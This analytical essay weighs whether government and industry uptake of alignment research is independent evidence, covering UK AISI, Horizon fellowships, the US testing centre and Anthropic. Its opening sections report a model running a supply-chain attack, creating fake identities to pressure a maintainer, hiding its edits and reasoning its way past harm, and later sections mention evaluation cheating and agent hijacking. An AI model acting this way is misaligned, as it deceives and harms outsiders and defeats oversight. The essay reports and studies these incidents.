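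In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach its users. The model proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, then created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

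AISI's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, staff had misconfigured the task so that it wrongly appeared to the agent to be impossible by permitted means, and AISI had no system for monitoring runs as they happened. Staff also hadn't told the agents not to deceive outsiders. AISI explains that the need for this instruction hadn't been clear with models that had gone through alignment training. Experts at a government laboratory had relied on the field's methods where failure could hurt someone, and the methods failed, which is a more direct test of whether they work than adoption usually provides.

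### What the investigation added

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had had better information. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work so far because it can handle only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the replies, and separately asked it about the target.

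After about four such insertions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 in place, it still attacked in every sample, so its stated view of the harm seemed to make no difference. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three samples out of 25.

Many of Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were poor. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude and inferred that an AI ran the project. A human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file, so the file is almost no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 such invalid arguments, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue its task. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so incompetence alone is unlikely to explain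 them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Their list may be one-sided, though, because they knew the maintainer was real, and people tend to be less alert to bad arguments for an answer they know is right.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in 1% or fewer. AISI had already published Astra's result in September, as *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Markovic, 2026) reports. Astra's rate is difficult to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Low rates also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical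 obstacles, not the harm it might do.

Anthropic had found some of this itself. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published six weeks before AISI's study, describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases and found none as serious. It had also noticed biased reasoning in Mythos 5, which it describes as an outlier among its models. In those four cases, though, someone had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so a belief that the targets were fake was easier to excuse.

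AISI contributed another incident, in which the internet access was intentional, and the experiments on the gap between what models say and what they do. It could also compare two rival companies' products while reading the models' full written reasoning, which neither company is likely to show the other. This ability is the best argument for having a government laboratory.

AISI's investigation was not completely independent of Anthropic. The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings. AISI also built its scenarios with a version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic had released, and used Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. But Anthropic agreed with findings that reflected badly on its own product, and the two organisations still differ over how far better training explains the improvement in its later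 models. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and later Claude models considered this much more often.

### Seventeen days without new models

AISI needed the companies' permission for all of this work, and in September 2026 it lost some of that permission. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the second time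 in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it was probably longer because Anthropic was withholding a model before the first report.

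The White House wanted American officials to go first and had not complained about the quality of AISI's tests, which if anything implies that testing is worthwhile. The episode is more informative about why companies cooperate. Anthropic shared its models while sharing was useful and had few drawbacks, and held one back when its own government preferred that. Few companies would defy their government over national security, so holding the model back doesn't prove bad faith, but it makes companies' earlier cooperation weaker evidence that they valued AISI's judgment for its own sake.

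AISI did regain access. On 23 October, it published results that covered Mythos 5.1, and it then tested Mythos 5.2 before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still think AISI should depend less on early access, and suggest that it help build a British industry of independent testers. They would also prefer that AISI not become a research funder, although it already pays for outside research through the Alignment Project.

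## Funded fellowships that place AI safety staff in US government

Britain put its AI specialists on the public payroll, but in Washington, donors who fund alignment research have paid for some specialists through fellowships that place technical experts in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The host gains a staff member at little or no cost. Whether that host counts as an outside adopter of the field's ideas depends partly on where the staff member came from.

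### How a placement works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known of these fellowships. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, is a political scientist who worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI and then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls that some CSET applicants knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, and that he had hardly any training programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, incubated a fellowship for such people and spent almost $3 million on its 2022 class.

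According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants for the 2027 class answer written questions, give references, and do interviews and a short paid work test. Those accepted train part-time for about three months, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then approach the offices they want to join, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and most receive several offers. The host directs the fellow's work and Horizon pays the salary, which is $130,000 a year at the standard level and at least $190,000 at a new senior level. Junior fellows earn $78,000 and can go only to think tanks.

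Horizon adds $17,000 towards benefits, so a class of 35 at the standard level would cost a little over $5 million a year. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed nearly 70 times that amount to AI safety in August 2026.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, mostly specialists in AI or biotechnology, and was preparing another 35 in 2026, its largest class so far. Over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. An earlier appraisal, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, put the share who stayed in such work at 100%. A fellowship's effect therefore outlasts the donor's payments. A former fellow at the State Department is an ordinary government employee, and the payroll would not show the donor's role.

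Federal agencies can also borrow outside staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and used the act to bring in his CSET colleague Benjamin Buchanan to work on AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it monthly. So donors did not pay for his time in government, but Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding.

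### Who pays Horizon

Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39%). Most of the rest came from charities that let donors pay into accounts and recommend grants from them. The filings name only the charity, not the donor.

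| Year | Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | Charities that pass on donors' money | Other named funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.1 million | $6.5 million | None recorded |
| 2023 | $11.8 million | Under $0.01 million | $0.1 million |
| 2024 | None recorded | $11.2 million | $0.3 million |

Some of the pass-through money for 2022 probably also came from Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy had provided launch grants, and the only large grant on record for that year came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. No similar evidence points to the donors for 2024, when 97% of the recorded money came through pass-through charities. Zwetsloot had said that Horizon needed a wide range of funders. It may have found them, but outsiders can't check whether the new money is independent of the old. The Chronicle listed two other supporters in 2023, one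 of which, the Maurice Amado Foundation, gave $25,000 over two years.

### What Politico reported

In October 2023, while Congress was working out how to regulate AI, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarises the findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation. Each of the three had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

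A dozen people is very few among the thousands who work for Congress, but these fellows were not placed at random. Suppose that ten of the 100 senators had such a fellow (an invented number). If those ten had been chosen by chance, the probability that all three of Schumer's lieutenants were among them would be about 1 in 1,350. An innocent explanation is that the senators who lead on AI are also the ones who most want AI staff. Heinrich, for example, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Horizon's first class. The clustering shows that the fellows were close to important decisions, but not that they changed anyone's mind.

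Critics have objected to the fellows for different reasons. Some told Politico that attention to long-term risks would distract Congress from regulating technology companies now. A year later, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, complained that the same network was helping the government control AI.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND, a research organisation that works mainly for the American government, was more directly involved in policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. In a letter to RAND released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz cites a second Politico investigation, which found that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the section containing these requirements. Matheny, by then the head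 of RAND, had acknowledged that RAND helped. A RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order reflected all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks before the order.

Cruz is partisan, and much of his letter is about alleged censorship of social media. He also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, when Moskovitz and Tuna finance it. But the ties he listed are real. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023, and Matheny was both a Horizon board member and an Anthropic trustee. Matheny and Alstott had worked together in the White House before they joined RAND, as VentureBeat notes. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND another $2.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, part of which he spent on a technology policy training programme.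 It gave a further $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

The order is poor evidence that anyone outside the network had independently examined the danger and reached the same conclusion, even though RAND's staff may well have been the best people to ask and White House officials were free to reject their drafts. An observer who already knew RAND's views and its role in drafting the order would learn only that the White House didn't object to including those views.

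Think tanks add to the double counting. Matsakis reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (2023) that several devoted to AI policy opened in the city that year, most of them linked to effective altruism. A senator's office that consulted its own fellow, a RAND analyst and one of these think tanks might believe it had three independent opinions, even though a single donor had helped pay for all of them.

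### The case for the fellowships

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon takes no policy positions and lets fellows and hosts decide what to work on. It refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to produce particular policies. Fellows had studied the fairness of AI tools, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia, and one had helped run the government's free COVID test and mask programme. Zwetsloot also said that former employees of AI companies are sometimes quite critical of them. The hosts also vary, and include both the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation and the Carnegie Endowment.

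The practice dates back to at least 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began sending scientists to work in Congress, with scientific societies paying for many of them. TechCongress, a non-profit that places technologists, sent 15 fellows to House and Senate offices in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. This 16th cohort advises on data privacy and energy as well as AI. Horizon differs in how few donors launched it. The societies behind the AAAS fellows, from physicists to psychologists, have different interests and are unlikely to push Congress the same way. The programmes aren't fully separate, however. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS.

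Host offices can turn down anyone they find dogmatic or useless, but they choose from candidates Horizon has already selected, they pay nothing, and nearly every fellow finds a place. An office that had to give up one of its own salaries would be more selective. Fellows can also bring a donor's priorities with them without being instructed to, because people who leave good jobs to work on AI policy tend to think that AI matters a great deal and would tell a senator so whoever was paying them.

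### Investors and companies on the other side

Companies with reasons to resist regulation spend far more money in Washington. Lazzaro points out that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent non-profit, although the companies were lobbying on many issues, including taxes and app stores.

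Investors also have people inside government. Venture capitalist David Sacks and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios chair President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. Kratsios was once chief of staff at investor Peter Thiel's firm, according to the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence. The group's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) counts one scientist among the council's first 13 appointees and describes the others as coming largely from big technology companies, cryptocurrency and the very rich.

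If a government's adoption of alignment research counts for less when staff with ties to the field advised it, a government's rejection of that research should also count for less when its advisers have ties of their own. Advisers who made their careers in technology investment are no more independent than a Horizon fellow when they tell a president that fears about AI are overblown, so their advice is weak evidence that alignment research is immature.

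### Scarce expertise or borrowed opinions?

Governments borrow experts from interested parties wherever few people understand a subject. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and members of both parties are trying again to revive it (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026). Scott Kupor, Trump's head of federal personnel, told graduates of the U.S. Digital Corps, a fellowship that the government runs itself, that the government "has starved for talent." The graduating class was the largest yet (Robles, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*, 2026). An office this short of expertise would gladly take a free specialist whether or not the specialist's field was sound, so the placement is evidence of little except the shortage.

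The positions an office takes after hosting a fellow could be more informative. If fellows mainly supply missing knowledge, offices that get the same knowledge elsewhere should reach similar positions. If fellows mainly bring in their field's priorities, those positions should be concentrated in the offices that hosted them. Simply comparing offices with and without fellows would mislead, because offices that ask for a fellow are already interested in the subject.

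A fairer comparison would be between offices that got a Horizon fellow and offices that wanted one but didn't get one. There should be plenty in the second group, since most fellows receive several offers. Suppose that 60% of the offices with fellows backed a bill on AI safety (these numbers are invented). If 55% of the second group backed it too, the fellows made little difference. If only 20% did, the placements probably account for most of the support. Researchers could also check whether an office's position changed when its fellow arrived, or compare offices that host Horizon fellows with those that host TechCongress fellows.

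Some of the relevant information is public. Horizon lists its fellows, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reports that House members from both parties wrote to their leaders in September 2026 asking for action on AI "warning shots" before a real catastrophe. A first step would be to check the signatories against the offices that have hosted fellows.

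### Placements under Trump

The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini describes in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026), but the fellowships have continued. Horizon trained its largest class in 2026 and still offers places in the executive branch for 2027. It has also added a "rapid response" fellowship that sends experienced people to executive offices as quickly as possible. However, agencies may not fill the places Horizon offers, and Horizon's totals don't separate agencies from Congress and think tanks, so agencies may be accepting fewer fellows than they did under Biden.

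Coefficient Giving, the original funder, has meanwhile built up its own presence in Washington. In July 2026, it hired Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy, a job that covers AI policy and government relations (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient Giving had supported from early on.

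Some politicians are now acting without a fellowship programme to prompt them. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, is recruiting an AI specialist directly. According to Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign…*, no House member seems to employ anyone who works only on AI, so the position appears to be a first for the House. Moran was already among the most active House Republicans on AI safety, so his interest predates the position.

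According to Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, the White House considered a plan in 2026 to require AI companies to get government testing and approval before releasing a model, and its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. Officials were meeting AI companies at the time about the threat that Mythos and other models posed to cybersecurity. The administration attacks the field's backers and takes advice from technology investors, so it had little reason to borrow an idea from alignment researchers unless something about the models had alarmed it. Even though the White House was only considering the plan, its interest is better evidence of danger than an order that RAND helped to draft. However, the danger that concerned officials was misuse by hackers, not misalignment.

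## The US institute under two administrations

In 2023 the Biden administration set up a small office in the Commerce Department to test AI models, and an alignment researcher soon took charge of its tests. The Trump administration, which attacks backers of alignment research, inherited the office in 2025. It has renamed the office twice, dropped a new director within days and stopped the office from publishing reviews of models, but the office still tests them.

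The change of administration is close to a natural experiment on whether the institute needed its original sponsors. The experiment is imperfect because AI models also became much better at hacking over the same period, which might have alarmed any government.

### Running on "couch change"

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, was about the fifth person to join and stayed until January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) recalls that Congress never authorised or funded the institute, so the department paid for it with the "couch change" in its budget. Stanford lent him to the government at no charge,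 which he thinks was one of his main qualifications.

"Never funded" may be slightly too strong. In March 2024, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million to establish the institute, according to VentureBeat. But the White House decided to create it. Reich names Benjamin Buchanan, who came from the donor-funded think tank CSET, as a chief architect of the executive order that the institute helped carry out. The institute's creation is therefore weak evidence that anyone outside the network had weighed the danger.

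AI companies had already agreed to let the government test new models before release. Reich took no part in those negotiations but doubts that they were difficult. A company that accepts outside tests can say it isn't the only one evaluating its models, and may face less liability after an accident. He worried that people would mistake the tests, which covered only a few risks, for a certificate of safety.

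Reich also has ties to the original patrons, having sat on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when it created Open Philanthropy. He nevertheless calls AI research in general highly immature as a profession compared with medicine or law, and complains that each company makes up its own version of red teaming (trying to provoke a model into misbehaving). Part of the institute's job was to make such tests repeatable by others, so its founders are unlikely to have thought the science was already mature.

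### An alignment researcher at a measurement agency

In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano, the co-inventor of modern RLHF whose research centre had launched METR, as head of AI safety. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job was to design and run tests for abilities that matter to national security. It did not include looking for better ways to align models. His colleagues included a former manager of defence research programmes and officials from the White House and elsewhere in Commerce, so the network supplied only part of the leadership, including the person responsible for the tests.

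A month before Christiano's appointment was announced, at least two anonymous sources told VentureBeat that NIST employees and scientists were threatening to resign. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source alleged that the department had rushed the hiring. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, called Christiano "extremely qualified" to test whether AI could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But he also understood why measurement scientists might be uneasy about a programme to evaluate hypothetical risks. After the announcement, Ars Technica found no public sign that any staff planned to leave.

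NIST's scientists would have been good outside judges of the field's testing methods. But they reportedly objected to Christiano's associations, and Raimondo reportedly chose him herself, so neither the protest nor the appointment is much evidence about the quality of the research.

In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties criticised AI safety research in a letter to NIST about its plans to fund the field, including a possible grant to RAND. They complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from responding to expert critics (Rep. Foushee's office, 2023). They also pointed to disagreement within the field about its scope and definitions. The committee's members had long supported NIST and were willing to see the government fund AI safety research, but they thought the existing work was immature and wanted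 NIST to choose its research partners carefully.

### A narrower mission

In early 2025 Trump's cuts to the federal workforce nearly destroyed the institute by accident. The layoffs threatened employees still on probation, and Fortune (2025) reported that they might end the institute because most of its staff were probationary. In March, though, Reich said that the vast majority of the staff were still there and that no company had withdrawn from testing. He thought the institute's narrow focus on national security had helped, since Trump's officials had as much reason as Biden's to worry about biological weapons.

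By late May the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. Axios' *Scoop: AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that a draft announcement gave it largely the same responsibilities. Days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name and announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The table compares Reich's description of the original institute with the mission in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

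| | Under Biden | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| Main risks | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; models that copy themselves without help | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"; backdoors in adversaries' systems |
| Role at home | Developing AI safety as a science and spreading its practices | Industry's main contact in government for testing |
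| Role abroad | Helping to launch a network with ten government members | Guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |

Lutnick's examples don't include a model that copies itself, the one risk in Biden's column that comes from alignment research. The other risks require a person who wants to do harm or a foreign government that has tampered with a model.

Some support for the institute was unrelated to alignment. The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) had urged Lutnick in May to expand the institute's role because they wanted to understand and prepare for China's progress in AI.

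### A director for four days

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. He was reportedly out after four days. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. According to the department's account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

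Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the company had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk. Burns probably lost the job because of that dispute, not because of any White House view on alignment research. Still, the administration dropped its own choice of director to avoid a link with Anthropic, so it was not testing AI models as a favour to Anthropic's allies.

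In May, CAISI announced agreements to examine models from three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, before release. Elon Musk's xAI had not joined the other big developers in helping the institute under Biden. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in revised form. The tests would take place in classified settings and focus on national security, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

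### Mythos and the executive order

By this time, Anthropic had built Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it to only about 40 organisations. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic, was reportedly using it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles took those worries seriously, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*.

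The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, counts Mythos among the motives for Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary testing framework that works as follows:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberspace, and set a threshold.
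2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump objected that it would stifle innovation. The final order expressly creates no licensing requirement. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role and doesn't mention CAISI. It also contains nothing about alignment. Its section on crime covers people who use AI to break into computers, but not AI systems that do so without being asked.

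A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the order. Unnamed sources expected CAISI to keep testing for the government's own use, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials thought the order had given CAISI's job to a new group.

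One obvious reason for secrecy is that a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But outsiders now learn only that the government is worried, and can't check its reasons. The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside can catch mistakes, and proposes that independent, federally funded research centres assess the tests.

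Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In his letter (Sen. Budd's office, 2026), he praised the institute for publicly comparing Chinese and American models and for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He wanted open results to help American developers compete, and he could want that without believing any of alignment researchers' claims about future AI.

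The administration soon acted on its worries, though this did some harm to an American company. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently after another company warned of a way round the models' safeguards. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that several agencies, including the NSA and the Treasury, joined the technical talks that followed. Some observers suspected that the Pentagon feud had played a part, but the administration's allies denied this. The episode would be stronger evidence that the models were dangerous if the administration had been on good terms with Anthropic.

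### A third name and no permanent director

Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not named one by November, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running the centre in the meantime.

By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name doesn't mean that the government has taken up the field's concern with superhuman systems. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page opens with the same statement as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

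The White House has also become more involved in running the centre. In about April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in a story published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the president.

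The US centre receives $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget and only about twice the cost of one class of Horizon fellows. The administration has kept the centre open, but hasn't funded it well enough to show much confidence in it.

### Did any alignment work continue?

The closest CAISI has come to alignment research under Trump seems to be *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a December 2025 post on its research blog. In it, Hamin and Edelman examine how AI agents find loopholes in the tasks evaluators set them. They point out that a scoring system has to capture what the evaluator intended and withstand attempts to game it. The same problem arose with the boat that circled in a lagoon to collect points.

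In their own work, the government's testers found models cheating on tests, one of alignment research's oldest examples. This supports the problem claim more directly than any worry about hackers does, but the support is still weak, because cheating on a test is not dangerous in itself. The remedy they discuss is also a better test, whereas an alignment researcher would want a model that doesn't cheat even when the test is bad.

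CAISI's experiments on agent hijacking are closer to conventional security, because the AI agent misbehaves on an attacker's orders. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, to make it do something harmful. Agents that resist known attacks can still be hijacked by new ones, so the tests have to keep changing.

Some publication has continued despite the halt on reviews of models. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain by using a model. CAISSI has also issued practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test models. Such incidents concern alignment researchers too, since several of the worst in 2026 happened when models being tested attacked outsiders without being told to. But a plan for containing a misbehaving model would be useful even if nobody knew how to train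 models to behave well.

CAISSI may be studying misaligned behaviour in secret. Its published work, however, includes no attempt to develop or check a way of aligning models.

### The security agencies' own reasons

The NSA and the Treasury were responsible for protecting government networks and banks long before Mythos, and they didn't need alignment researchers to recognize that a machine able to find flaws in software threatens those systems. On this account, the testing survived because it had become ordinary security work, and the institute's origins made no difference.

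Most of the evidence is consistent with the government testing models for national security. The NSA now makes the main decision about each model, rather than the institute that Christiano helped build. The executive order covers only cyber abilities, and members of Congress who defended the institute mostly talked about China. In September, the White House insisted on testing new models before the British institute did.

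The field has a stronger claim to have influenced the design of Trump's order. Its tests and threshold resemble the safety frameworks that METR proposed in 2023, and its drafters inherited an institute where one of the idea's originators had designed the tests. The drafters may not have borrowed the idea from the field, because governments have long put extra controls on technologies above a certain level of performance. Even so, people with no loyalty to the field decided that testing models before release was worth keeping.

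The survival of the tests is some evidence that advanced models pose a serious security risk, but almost no evidence that RLHF or debate will keep a superhuman system under control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tests had a 0.9 probability of surviving if the risk was serious and 0.5 if it wasn't, since rivalry with China or habit might have kept them going. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, and an observer who started at even odds should become 64% confident that the risk is serious. For the claim about RLHF and debate, the ratio is about 1, because officials would test a model's ability to break into a bank whether or not those methods worked, and might test harder if they didn't.

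Trump came closer to the problem claim, which concerns misalignment rather than misuse by hackers, in September 2026. He responded to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control by asking the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. He has also asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI's risks. Incidents seem to have persuaded him when years of research had not, and his request required very little of the government. By November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. It had finalised its testing framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

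## Anthropic: shared founders, investors and donors

The White House dropped Collin Burns as head of the American testing institute because he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's founders were doing alignment research before they started the company, so its use of the field's methods isn't adoption of new ideas. The field's donors also supplied much of its early money. Supporters of alignment research could still point to Anthropic as their greatest success, because it trains its models with those methods, employs many of the field's researchers, and went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

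### A grant, a board seat and a shared house

Two of the founders had close ties to the field's largest donor years before they started Anthropic. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy explained why it was giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money.

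It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Three months later, Amodei, Christiano and others published the paper that brought preference training to modern neural networks.

Open Philanthropy hoped that involvement with a leading AI company would raise the "general profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk. A donor who pays a company partly to give a subject legitimacy can't later cite the company's interest as independent evidence that the subject deserves it.

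Open Philanthropy did not create OpenAI, though. OpenAI had other sources of money, and Open Philanthropy had disagreed with its early enthusiasm for distributing AI widely. Commenters on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* also say that a single director's influence is hard to establish. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, so his seat can't explain why OpenAI paused training in 2026.

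In 2017 Open Philanthropy thought that only one other organisation, DeepMind, clearly fitted its description of a leading AI developer working towards transformative AI. Jaan Tallinn had been an early investor in DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014 and has funded its safety research since then. Google had no obligation to the patrons and could have closed the safety team, so its continued support is better evidence than Tallinn's original investment.

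### Seven founders and their first investors

Anthropic's founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. All seven had worked at OpenAI. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that they left partly because they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much and safety too little.

When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment round that May, it listed its team's earlier research, including learning from human preferences and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set much of the field's early agenda. The list also included GPT-3 and the *scaling laws*, which describe how models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase.

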